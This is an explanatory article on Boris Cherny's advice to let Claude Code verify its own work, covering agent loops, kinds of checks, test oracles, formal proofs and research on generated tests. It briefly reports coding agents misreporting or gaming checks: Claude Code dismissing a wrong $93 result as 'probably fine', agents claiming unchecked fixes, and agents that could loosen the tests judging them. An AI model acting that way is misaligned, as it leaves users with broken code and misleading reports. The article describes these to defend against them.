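# Boris Cherny's advice to let Claude Code check its own work

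## What Cherny advised, and how a coding agent works

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in repeated steps to finish a programming task. The user types a request in ordinary language, often in a terminal (the text window in which programmers run commands), and the agent works on the user's project until it stops and reports back. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, created Claude Code. On 2 January 2026 he posted 13 tips on X about how he uses it. The last was to give Claude, the model inside Claude Code, a way to verify its work. He said this makes the final result two to three times better.

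Cherny advises self-verification, in which the agent checks its own work before handing it back. A check is anything the agent can run or look at that shows whether the work meets a stated condition, such as a test, a screenshot or a build (the step that turns source code into a program that runs). The agent, rather than a programmer, runs the check, reads the result and acts on it.

### The thread of 2 January 2026

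Cherny wrote the thread because many people had asked how he uses Claude Code. Most of it is about how he organises his work. InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator*, which draws on the thread and his replies to readers, reports that he runs five sessions at once in his terminal and another five to ten on Anthropic's website. Each local session has its own copy of the code so that their edits do not conflict. He abandons 10 to 20 percent of sessions when something unexpected happens. To prepare a pull request (a code change submitted for review before it joins the main code), he starts in plan mode, where Claude reads and proposes but edits nothing. He goes back and forth with Claude until he likes the plan, then lets it write the code, usually in one go.

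Some of the earlier tips also involve checking. Cherny's team keeps a CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of every session, and adds Claude's mistakes to it so that Claude does not repeat them. A script tidies the formatting after each edit so that small inconsistencies do not fail the automatic checks on a pull request. For very long tasks, he either asks Claude to verify its work with a second agent at the end or sets up a script that does so more reliably.

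Cherny's last tip states this as a general rule. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Codes* (2026), a roundup of that month's commentary on the tool, quotes the tip's opening. Cherny wrote that "probably the most important thing to get great results out of Claude Code" is to "give Claude a way to verify its work". With that feedback loop, he added, "it will 2-3x the quality of the final result". In such a loop, the agent does the work, runs a check, reads the result and revises until the check passes.

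Cherny gave an example from his own work. Claude uses a Chrome extension to test every change he makes to claude.ai/code, the web version of Claude Code. InfoQ quotes him as saying that Claude opens a browser, tries out the interface and "iterates until the code works and the UX feels good", where UX means the user's experience of the page. A check can give a yes-or-no answer on whether the code works, but whether the UX "feels good" depends on the model's taste.

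Cherny added that verification differs from one field to another. It can be as simple as running a single command, or it can involve running a test suite or trying the app in a browser or phone simulator. He closed by urging users to invest in making verification "rock-solid".

Cherny gave no measurement to support the figure. He did not say what he counted as quality, which tasks he had in mind, or what Claude had been doing in the sessions he was comparing against. The figure seems to be an estimate from an experienced user with a strong reason to like the product, and the "probably" in front of the tip suggests he meant it loosely.

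### Dogan's post

That same evening, another post about Claude Code appeared on X and spread much more widely. It was by Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google who works on the Gemini API, which lets outside programs use Google's models. She wrote that her team had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, systems that coordinate several AI agents working on one job, and that people disagreed about the various options. She gave Claude Code a description of the problem and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". The post drew 5.4 million views within hours, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

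She gave more details in her replies, some of which Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, collected on 4 January. The prompt was three paragraphs long and contained nothing proprietary, because she could not share proprietary information. She was building a toy version based on existing ideas to evaluate the tool. She had already said in the original exchange that the result was imperfect and that she was still working on it.

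On 4 January she posted a longer clarification. Over the past year, Google had built several versions of the system, each with tradeoffs, and none was clearly best. An agent prompted with the best ideas that survived that year could produce a decent toy version in about an hour. Hers was a useful starting point but not fit for production. She wrote that it takes years to learn what works in real products, and that building "isn't that hard anymore" once someone has that knowledge.

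It is hard to say how much of the year's thinking went into the three paragraphs. In her clarification, she said she had prompted Claude Code with the surviving ideas. Yet in another reply that day, quoted by PPC Land, she said that she knew the ideal architecture by then and that Claude Code had arrived at it "without instructions". The two statements can both be true, because someone who has spent a year on a problem will describe it in a way that reveals much of the answer. Gene Sobolev, an engineer who replied to her, said he had rebuilt a three-year project in a couple of hours because he had already worked on it for three years, whereas a new idea had taken him months just to understand.

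Readers on the programmers' forum Hacker News disagreed about the same point. In the discussion preserved on frontpage, a mirror of the forum, one commenter said the year had been spent getting people to agree, and that Claude had not helped with that. Another took Dogan to mean that the model had independently found the solution her colleagues spent months arguing over. Several asked for the prompt or the code and complained that neither was public. *The Influentists* (Carette, 2026) extends that complaint to prominent engineers in general, accusing them of announcing impressive results first and supplying the context later. The criticism is a little harsh on Dogan, who supplied the context within two days, but nobody can repeat what she did without the prompt.

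Dogan's advice to sceptics has held up better than the headline. She wrote that they should try building something complex with a coding agent "on a domain you are already an expert of", so that they can judge the result themselves. In her experiment, she checked Claude's work herself. She could tell a good orchestrator from a bad one because she had spent a year looking at both.

### Which post came first

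Much of the press coverage combined the two stories. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team…* (2026) reported Dogan's post and then Cherny's tips, saying only that the tips came "around the same time". The posts can be dated more exactly because X assigns each one a number that encodes when it was posted. Dividing that number by 4,194,304 (two to the power of 22) and dropping the remainder gives the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010.

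Cherny posted his thread three hours and 58 minutes before Dogan's post, according to the times encoded in their post numbers. The number of Cherny's thread, 2007179832300581177, decodes to 19:59 UTC on 2 January. The number of Dogan's post, which a commenter linked in the discussion on frontpage, is 2007239758158975130 and decodes to 23:57 UTC the same day. PPC Land gives the time of Dogan's post as 12:57 AM on 3 January without naming a time zone, which is the same moment in Central European Time.

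So the thread cannot have been an answer to her post. There is also no sign that Cherny replied to her afterwards. PPC Land quotes several responses, including one from the investor Paul Graham, but none from Cherny. Mowshowitz quotes both Cherny and Dogan without connecting them, and InfoQ covers the thread without mentioning Dogan.

The key points at the top of The Decoder's article place the feedback loop that "can double or triple the output quality" directly below Dogan's account of a year's work done in an hour, so a quick reader could assume that the loop explains the speed. Dogan's post and her clarification don't mention Claude Code running a test or any other check. Her story is evidence of what an agent can build for an expert who knows what she wants, but it neither supports nor undermines Cherny's figure.

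### The agent's cycle

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. For that it needs surrounding software, which Anthropic calls a harness. Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as reading a file, changing a file or running a command. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it produces a tool request, the harness carries out the action, after getting the user's permission if the action might change something. The harness adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which produces its next step based on the result. A long task can take many of these rounds. The turn normally ends when the model produces a message without a tool request.

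Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* sorts the rounds into three phases, which blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Suppose a user complains that a booking program sometimes charges for one day too few on long stays. To gather context, Claude searches the project for the function that counts the days, reads it, and finds that it assumes 365 days in every year. Claude then takes action by editing the function to add a day whenever the departure year is a leap year. The new code looks reasonable but is wrong. A stay from 1 January 2024 to 1 January 2025 lasts 366 days, but the function still returns 365 because it checks only 2025, which is not a leap year.

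What happens next depends on whether Claude can run something to check its edit. If the project has a test for that stay, the command's output shows that the expected value was 366 and the actual value was 365. The harness adds this output to the text the model reads, giving it information it did not get from reading its own code. Claude then changes the function to check every day in the stay, reruns the test, sees it pass and stops. Without the test, Claude can judge the edit only by how it looks. It reports that it has fixed the bug, and the user discovers the bug is still there when a customer is billed incorrectly.

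Verification is thus already part of the ordinary cycle, and an agent will often run whatever tests it finds without being told. Cherny's tip is to give the agent something to check its work with. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that in an ordinary turn, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context from the user. In its example, a user asks for a like button, and Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back something it believes works. The user then tries the button by hand and writes the next prompt.

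Anthropic writes in its best practices guide that "Claude stops when the work looks done." Without a check to run, Claude can only go by how the work looks, and mistakes remain until the user notices them. Appearance is a poor signal because Claude judges the code with the same understanding of the problem it had when writing it. If it has misunderstood how leap years affect the count, it will misunderstand this again when it rereads the code. For a related reason, Anthropic recommends reviewing code in a fresh session, where Claude won't be biased toward code it has just written.

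Mowshowitz gives an example from Noam Brown, who wrote poker-playing programs for his doctorate. Over the holidays Brown used coding agents to build a poker solver, a program that computes good strategy for the last round of betting. As a sanity check, he asked Claude Code for the expected value of always folding when the player has $100 in the pot. The answer should be a loss of $100, but Claude Code reported that its algorithm gave a loss of $93. When Brown remarked that this was strange, it replied that 93 was close to 100 and so probably fine. In fact the algorithm had a bug. It did not properly account for how the cards in one player's hand limit what the other can hold. Brown found the bug because he knew the subject. A script that compared the output with exactly −100 would have reported a failure immediately.

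The case also shows that running something is not enough. Claude Code saw the number but had no fixed requirement to compare it with, so it applied a lenient standard of its own.

### The context window

Every round of the cycle adds text, and the model can take only a limited amount into account at once. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). The window holds the whole conversation, including all the messages, every file Claude has read and the output of every command. According to Anthropic, a single debugging session can use tens of thousands of tokens, and performance gets worse as the window fills. Claude may begin to "forget" earlier instructions or make more mistakes. Anthropic bases most of the practices in its guide on this constraint.

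When the context window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. The summary is meant to keep what matters, but some details are lost. Mowshowitz mentions a user who turned this feature off for that reason and preferred to start a new session. The loss could disrupt a feedback loop, because an agent that no longer has the exact test command in its context may well run a different one or none. Anthropic suggests adding a line to CLAUDE.md that tells Claude to preserve the list of modified files and any test commands when it summarizes the conversation.

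A feedback loop also uses up the context window. Each failed attempt adds an edit, a command and its output, so if a test suite prints pages of text, an agent may work worse on its tenth attempt than on its second. Anthropic advises users who have corrected Claude more than twice on the same issue to clear the conversation and start again with a better prompt, because failed approaches clutter the context. That advice is about corrections by a person, but the output of a failing check takes up context in the same way. A check that prints one clear line about what went wrong is therefore more useful to an agent than one that prints everything.

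The instruction file also takes up space in the context window, since Claude Code loads it at the start of every session. InfoQ reports that Cherny said in his thread that his team's CLAUDE.md was about 2,500 tokens long. Anthropic warns that a bloated file leads Claude to ignore the instructions in it, which would include an instruction to run the tests.

### The advice since January 2026

Anthropic's guide now lists Cherny's tip as its first practice, "Give Claude a way to verify its work", ahead of planning and writing precise prompts. The guide is undated, so it is unclear whether the practice moved to the top because of his thread. The guide goes further than Cherny did on how strictly to enforce the check, with options ranging from a line in the prompt to a script that stops the agent from finishing while the check still fails. It also advises users to have Claude show evidence, such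 as the command it ran and the output, rather than just claim success.

Anthropic's help page *Claude Code power user tips* calls verification "the #1 Tip" and recommends it to readers who plan to adopt only one practice. The wording follows Cherny's closely, down to the list of commands, test suites, simulators and browsers, but Anthropic makes a milder claim in its own name. Cherny wrote that a feedback loop would "2-3x" the quality, while the help page says it will "markedly improve" it. Anthropic gives no reason for the change, which may just be caution in a company document.

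In a later set of tips on lesser-known features, Cherny put the most emphasis on using the Chrome extension for work on websites. He compared Claude to a human engineer, who probably wouldn't make a good-looking website without being allowed to use a browser. With a browser, Claude can look at the page and keep adjusting it. He also found the extension more reliable than similar tools that connect through MCP, a standard for linking models to outside software. Anthropic repeats the comparison on its help page and says that the Claude Code team uses the extension every time it works on web code. According to InfoQ's summary of his earlier replies to the January thread, Cherny said that code is already in good shape by the time an engineer reads a pull request, so his colleagues can spend their time on review and steering.

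Anthropic's newer material focuses more on how to build the check. *Getting started with loops* recommends writing the steps a person would otherwise perform by hand into a skill, a written procedure that Claude Code can load and follow when relevant. It also observes that Claude verifies its work more easily the more quantitative the checks are. *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* extends this advice to any rule a team keeps having to enforce by hand. One of its examples is a rule to reject any database change that deletes a column without first providing for the data in it.

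*Give Claude a feedback loop*, a lesson in Anthropic's online course, adds a warning that the January tip did not include: Claude should have no way to loosen the tests that will judge its fix. In the lesson, the user commits the test to the project's history before Claude starts on the fix, then blocks all edits to the test files while Claude works.

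## Deciding what counts as done and choosing a check

An agent can run a feedback loop only if it has a condition it can test without asking anyone. "Improve the status page" contains no such condition. Anthropic's course suggests targets the agent can test, such as every test in a named file passing, a screenshot matching an attached design, or a web service returning a success code and the new field. The agent and the user would interpret any of these results the same way.

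### From a request to a condition

Suppose a user types "add a function that validates email addresses". The request leaves several questions open. The function could return false for an invalid address or raise an error. It could accept or reject a plus sign in the name, or a domain with no dot. Claude will settle each question, and the user may not find out what it chose until a customer can't sign up.

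Here is a version that Claude can check:

> Write a function `is_valid_email` in `signup.py` that takes a string and returns True or False. It should return True for `ana@example.com` and `ana+news@example.co.uk`. It should return False for `ana`, `ana@example`, `ana@.com` and an empty string. Turn these six cases into tests, run them, and revise the function until they all pass.

The tests use the function name to call the code and the samples to check its results. Writing the samples also makes the user decide which email addresses to accept. For instance, the mail standards allow a domain with no dot, but a public sign-up form has good reason to refuse one.

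Say Claude's first attempt looks for an @ with a dot somewhere after it. Five tests pass and one fails, because the function returns True for `ana@.com`. Claude changes the function to require at least one character between the @ and the dot, reruns the tests and sees all six pass, without the user having to look at anything in between.

For a larger feature, which needs more than six samples, Anthropic suggests having Claude interview the user and write a specification before writing any code. It advises that the specification name the files involved, state what is out of scope and end with a step that tests the whole feature.

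### The kinds of check

Tests are only one kind of check. The kinds below are ordered roughly by how much they establish, from least to most, and the later ones tend to require more resources.

A formatter puts code into a fixed layout. A linter reads the source without running it and flags suspicious patterns, such as an unused variable. Claude gets back a list of files, line numbers and broken rules. A linter would flag a library that `signup.py` loads but never uses, but it wouldn't flag a function that accepts `ana@.com`. Most languages have a standard tool that takes minutes to set up. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to write a hook, a script that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point, so that the linter runs after every edit.

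A type checker also works without running the program. It compares the kind of value one part of the code supplies with the kind another part expects. If the sign-up form passed `is_valid_email` a customer record instead of a string, the checker would show Claude the line and the mismatch. It wouldn't detect the function returning the wrong answer for an address, because True and False have the same type. Java and Rust compilers already check types, but in Python someone first has to add type annotations, which is slow in an old project.

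The build shows whether the parts fit together into a program. Claude reads the error messages and the exit code, a number that a command returns when it ends (zero for success, anything else for failure). A build catches missing files, undeclared libraries and code that the compiler can't parse, but it doesn't call the new function. Most projects already have a build command, so using it as a check mostly means waiting for it to finish.

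Claude can check a program's behaviour by comparing its output with a saved copy. A script runs the program on a fixed input and compares the result with a file from an earlier run, and Claude reads the lines that differ. This takes one run to set up and suits work that should change nothing visible, such as reorganising the code behind a monthly report. However, the saved file may itself be wrong. If someone had saved the booking program's output before the leap-year fix, the file would contain 365, and the correct answer of 366 would fail. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, their November audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe how expected results copied from a buggy program can preserve the fault that needs to change.

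A test suite contains the expected result for each case that someone thought to test. When a test fails, Claude can read its name, the expected value and the actual one. The suite catches faults in those cases, including old features that a new edit breaks, but misses faults in cases nobody thought of. Even tests that run every line of the code can miss faults, because a test can run a line without checking what the line produced. Writing a suite takes effort because someone has to decide every expected result, and it matters whether the agent or a person does so.

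Tests often call one function in isolation. A live run starts the whole application and uses it, for example by submitting the sign-up form with `ana@.com` and reading the response, the log or the page in a browser. This would catch a form that never calls `is_valid_email`, a mistake all six tests would miss. A live run complements a test suite but can't replace it, because it covers only a few paths through the code. It also needs a working database, test accounts and whatever else the application depends on.

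A formal proof shows that code has a stated property for every input, and a program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Claude could prove that `is_valid_email` accepts exactly the strings that some written grammar allows, but no proof can show that the grammar is right for this sign-up form. Someone also has to write the property down precisely, and until recently the proof could take experts years.

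A sensible choice is the easiest check that would fail if the code did not do what the user asked. For a renamed variable, that may be the type checker. For the email function, it is running the six samples and submitting the form once.

### One command and a healthy output

Most projects need several of these checks. Anthropic recommends wrapping them in a single command, such as `make test`, that returns a non-zero exit code on failure. In a Python project, the file that defines the command might contain this:

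```make
check:
	ruff format --check .
	ruff check .
	mypy .
	pytest
```

`make check` runs the formatter, linter, type checker and tests in turn. It stops at the first failure and returns an error code.

If a single command runs both the linter and the tests, Claude can't run the linter and forget the tests. An error code is also less open to interpretation than a bare figure like the $93 from Noam Brown's poker solver. Other scripts can act on the error code, including a hook that keeps Claude from stopping early.

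An exit code is reliable only if the script passes failures on. By default, a shell script returns the exit code of its last command, so if a test fails and the build after it succeeds, the script returns zero unless it is set to stop at errors. A failure can also be lost when an agent shortens a long output by piping it through `tail`, which prints the last few lines. The shell then normally returns the exit code from `tail`, which is zero even if the test failed.

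Researchers have made similar mistakes. Wu and colleagues describe an early study of automatic repair that used the PHP interpreter under repair to help judge its own tests. They also cite work on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that uses hidden tests to check an agent's fixes. Correcting the program that read the test logs, without altering the tests, changed the results for 79 patches (proposed code changes).

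For this reason the agent also needs to know what healthy output looks like. Anthropic advises listing each command in CLAUDE.md with an example, and its sample requires the build to finish with the words "Build succeeded" and the linter to give no warnings. For the email function, a healthy test run ends with "6 passed". The test runner pytest also exits with code zero when five tests pass and one is skipped, so Claude needs the expected count to notice the missing test. If a harmless warning appears in every run, the example also shows Claude that the warning is normal and can be left alone.

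### Passing a check and being correct

Claude's second version of `is_valid_email` passes all six tests but wrongly accepts `ana smith@example.com`. None of the test samples contained a space.

Wu and colleagues call a patch plausible if it passes a particular set of tests. A patch is correct if the program then behaves as intended on everything it is supposed to handle. Six strings are a tiny sample of what people type into a form, so passing those tests is only limited evidence that a patch is correct. More tests would help, but each one needs a source for its expected answer.

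The source of that answer is called a test oracle. Much software has no reliable oracle, which is known as the test oracle problem. Brown had an oracle for what always folding should cost, because he already knew the answer, but he had none for the best way to play a difficult hand, which the solver was meant to work out. Andrews and Zhang (2026) met the same problem with Python in *Formalizing CPython*. Python has a reference manual but no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython, the program that runs most Python code, does. Testing another program against CPython can show that the two agree, but not that CPython is right.

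Crashes are easier to check for because a crash is a fault in almost any program, so automated tools can search for them without knowing what the program is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that these tools rarely detect, where software runs normally but breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. The researchers tried four ways of finding these bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

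One study in the audit shows that patches can pass their tests and still be wrong. The researchers took 877 patches that three systems had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. When they ran all the developers' available tests, 68 of the patches failed. They then generated new tests to compare each patch with the developers' own fix, and 260 patches behaved differently, most of which the developers' tests had missed. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. Even with the issue, the patch and the official fix in front of them, they could not say whether two thirds of the patches they examined were right.

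Stricter tests can reject good solutions. When another team strengthened the tests for the same benchmark, it found that 53 of the 500 tasks now had tests tied to incidental behaviour of the developers' fix, so a good solution that worked differently could fail. Expert review can also be inconclusive. In a study where five professionals reviewed each of 189 patches, all five agreed on only 118.

The experiment closest to Cherny's advice had models revise their patches against tests that another system had generated. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 229 first attempts passed those tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the feedback loop, 251 passed the generated tests, but 64 of them failed the hidden ones. The loop therefore added 22 patches that passed the generated tests, but the number that passed both sets rose by only eight, from 179 to 187.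 Counting only passes on the generated tests would make the loop look almost three times as helpful as it was.

The audit proposes recording five things about any test evidence. The last column applies them to the email function.

| What to record | What it includes | The email function |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, when, and what the agent saw of them or their results while working | The user chose the samples in advance, and Claude saw all six |
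| Behavioural scope | Which features and inputs the tests exercise | Six strings, none containing a space |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected answers come from, and whether the same model produced both the answers and the code | The user supplied the answers |
| Execution integrity | Software versions, which tests ran, and any skips, errors or timeouts | Six passed and none skipped |
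| Label adjudication | Who judged the result correct, by what rule, and which cases remain in dispute | Nobody has decided about addresses with accented letters |

Wu and colleagues offer this record as a way to describe evidence and do not turn it into a score. They have not tested whether keeping one leads to better decisions. The full record would be excessive for a small function, but the second row alone would have exposed the missing space.

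### What a formal proof covers

A proof removes the sampling problem because it covers all inputs that meet its conditions. It begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes the argument, and the proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models very well. It doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker is extremely hard to fool. It rejects an invalid proof, and the agent has to try again.

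The largest demonstration so far is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on 22 October 2026. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. These tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes, but even after years without a crash, an untried input could still cause one. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude had to prove that no input could cause a failure.

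EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee covering 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. For any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a condition in the code that must hold when the program reaches it). The work took a few weeks, and the proof checker Rocq verified the results.

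The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof. Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

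The project avoided the oracle problem by proving a property that every library should have. The proofs therefore don't show that a library gives the right answers, apart from any assertions in the fuzz tests. An image decoder that turned every picture grey without crashing would pass. The guarantee also applies to a model of a computer, in which a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in runs under Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover faults caused by interactions between threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or misbehaving hardware. Most servers and desktop computers use other processors, so they run different compiled code from the code Claude proved safe.

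Where a written standard exists, a proof can go further. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published description of its format. Claude proved that a new interpreter for part of the Python language matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. A proof can't show that such a description is accurate, so the researchers compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

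Anything outside the specification can still fail. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results: 105 million runs, no memory errors in the application's own code, and two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run, so a user of the program would still have had the bug even though the proofs held.

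In September 2026 Cherny tried formal methods by having Claude describe the code of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests fixing bugs, some of which depended on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but point out that a checked proof shows only that a particular model of the code meets a particular specification. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying that the difficult part remains, but the point is sound. Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, adds in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a correct design doesn't guarantee correct code, and that verification can't begin until someone has a property to verify.

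Andrews and Zhang deal with the gap between model and code by testing the model before proving anything about it. Their agents copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line and ran each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. An agent attempted a proof only after these tests, and a second agent had to accept the work before the function counted as done. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had reached about 16 percent of CPython. It had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

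## Writing tests that can guide the agent

A bug that reaches users has got past every test the project had, so an agent needs a new test before it can fix the bug in a feedback loop. This reproduction test, which the agent usually writes itself, fails while the bug is present and should pass once it is gone. A test that passes only when the program behaves wrongly can leave the program worse off than having no test, so the order of the work and the source of the expected answer both matter.

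### Fixing a bug test-first

Take the booking program that charges one day too few for a stay from 1 January 2024 to 1 January 2025.

1. Ask for a test and nothing else: "`count_days` returns 365 for this stay, but the right answer is 366. Write a test that reproduces the bug. Don't change `booking.py` yet." The agent has no fix yet, so it can't copy the expected answer from its own new code.
2. Have the agent run the test on the unfixed program, where it must fail. This rules out a test that passes with or without a fix.
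3. Read the failure message. It should show 365 where the test requires 366. A test can also fail because of a misspelt function name, a missing library or a database that isn't running. Those failures reveal nothing about the bug, and an agent could make the test pass just by correcting the spelling.
4. Save the test by committing it to the project's history. If the agent later changes 366 to 365, the edit will show up in a comparison.
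5. Ask for the fix: "Change `count_days` so that this test passes. Don't edit the test. If you think the test is wrong, stop and tell me why." Changing the program is then the only permitted way to pass, and a hook can enforce the ban on editing the test.
6. Run the new test, then the whole suite. The suite can reveal a fix that breaks something else. The new test stays in the suite as a regression test, which checks that later changes don't bring the bug back.

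The second step is easy to skip, but agents often write tests that fail it. In *TESTEVO-BENCH*, Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) gave four agent setups 746 tasks from open-source Java projects. Each task included a code change, and the agent had to write tests for the new behaviour. Depending on the setup, 17 to 20 percent of the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't detect whether the change was there.

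A reproduction test may also cover less than the bug does. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash in the web browser qutebrowser that occurred when the settings contained a number or a true/false value in place of a group of named values. The bug report mentioned code that loops over those values. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote tests for the seven functions with such loops but missed an eighth function, which had no such loop but crashed on the same settings. Before asking for the fix, it is worth having the agent search for other code that would fail on the same input.

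Some bugs are hard to reproduce in a test. In another of their cases, a function in the automation tool Ansible had to raise an error when it ran in a parent process, one that has started other processes. mini-SWE-Agent, a simple research agent, spent 14 steps trying to set up a test for this, gave up and submitted a patch with the wrong condition. The researchers' own system found the mistake without running anything, by tracing a specific case through the code line by line. Tracing is weaker evidence than a test because the model can misjudge what a line does, but it is better than submitting the patch unchecked.

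### The same mistake in the fix and the test

An agent that writes a fix and its test in the same session bases both on the same understanding of the problem. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) illustrates this with a function that fails only on an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may fix the ordinary case and then test only that case. The test passes and the agent reports success, but the bug is still there. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, since it can overlook the empty list in those too.

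They also show how a separate test caught a real mistake of this kind. Issue 14765 in Django, a framework for building websites in Python, concerns an optional argument called `real_apps`. If the caller supplies it, it must be a set (a Python collection without duplicates), and Django should raise an error for anything else. An agent's first patch amounted to this:

```python
if real_apps:
    assert isinstance(real_apps, set)
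```

The second line raises an error if `real_apps` isn't a set. But Python treats an empty list as false, so the first line skips the check when the caller passes one. A second agent, which hadn't seen this patch, had written a test that used an empty list and required an error, so the patch failed. The first agent then changed the first line to `if real_apps is not None:`, which runs the check on any value other than `None`, and the test passed.

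If the first agent had written the test itself, it could easily have tested only a non-empty list, and its faulty patch would then have passed.

A good failure message can also show the agent that it is working in the wrong place. Sphinx, a documentation tool, garbled a parameter of type `dict(str, str)` because it split the text at the first space, which was inside the type. The agent's first patch changed an unrelated part of Sphinx. The test's output showed the expected text, `name (dict(str, str))`, beside the actual text, `str) name (dict(str,)`. With that output, the agent found the right file and fixed the bug in two rounds, although it left the unrelated edit in the patch.

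In Claude Code, a user can get this separation by having one session write the test and a new session write the fix. A subagent, a second instance of the model with its own context window, can also write the test. The two instances may still misread a vague bug report in the same way, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore helps if the user, who knows what the program is supposed to do, reads the expected value in the test, which takes a few seconds.

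### When a test makes the result worse

ExecCritic, which Tao and colleagues released in September 2026, builds this separation into a complete system. A test agent reads the bug report and the faulty code, then submits a test, the exact command to run it and a short statement of the behaviour it checks. The statement must also list other plausible readings of the report and any details the test deliberately leaves open. A controlling program runs the test on a clean copy of the faulty code and accepts it only if it fails for a reason other than the test setup. The test agent has five attempts.

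The controlling program then freezes the test. A separate repair agent writes a first patch without any feedback. If the patch fails the frozen test, the agent sees the output, but not the test's code, and can revise up to five times. The process ends when a patch passes, but the agent can also submit a failing patch if it concludes that the test is wrong.

The researchers measured the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks in which the final patch passes the benchmark's hidden tests. Both agents used Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. They also tried tests from GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, and tests from the benchmark itself. The researchers counted a generated test as valid if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix.

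| Source of the tests | Issues with a valid test | Resolve rate, original repair agent | Resolve rate, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The original Qwen model's tests lowered the resolve rate from 61.2 to 57.3 percent. Every test that reached the repair agent had failed on the faulty code, so that failure alone doesn't make a test useful. If a test checks for the wrong behaviour, a correct patch fails it too, and the repair agent may then revise the patch until it is wrong. When GPT-5.6-sol's tests replaced the Qwen model's and nothing else changed, the rate rose to 65.3 percent.

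Training both Qwen agents brought the rate to 72.6 percent. During training, the test agent earned rewards for valid tests, and larger ones for tests that distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. The trained repair agent reached 68.3 percent without tests, so the tests added 4.3 of the 11.4 points gained.

The comparison is also uneven because the full system used extra computation to write tests and revise patches, and the 61.2 percent baseline did neither. The revisions were fairly short, averaging 13 extra steps in the 120 runs that needed them, but writing the tests took additional computation. The experiment can't show what the baseline would have achieved with the same amount of computation, for instance by making a second attempt.

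In another experiment, closer to how people use current coding agents, GPT-5.6-sol wrote both the tests and the fixes, and its resolve rate rose from 81.5 to 85.7 percent. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks often involve several files, the rate rose only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent. With the benchmark's own tests it reached 73.4 percent, so better tests could have helped a good deal.

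Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little of a Pro task. The median Pro task has three hidden tests for the requested change, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified, and the average is about 14, compared with about three. Their explanation is plausible, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways. If it is right, a request with several requirements probably needs at least one test for each, written before the agent starts.

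### Why imperfect tests can still help

*REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more encouraging conclusion, that even imperfect tests can substantially improve an agent's work. The system turns a bug report into a detailed description of the requirements, then uses that description to write a patch and ten test scripts. If the patch fails any script, an agent looks for conflicts, omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. The system then revises the requirements, patch and tests together, for up to four rounds.

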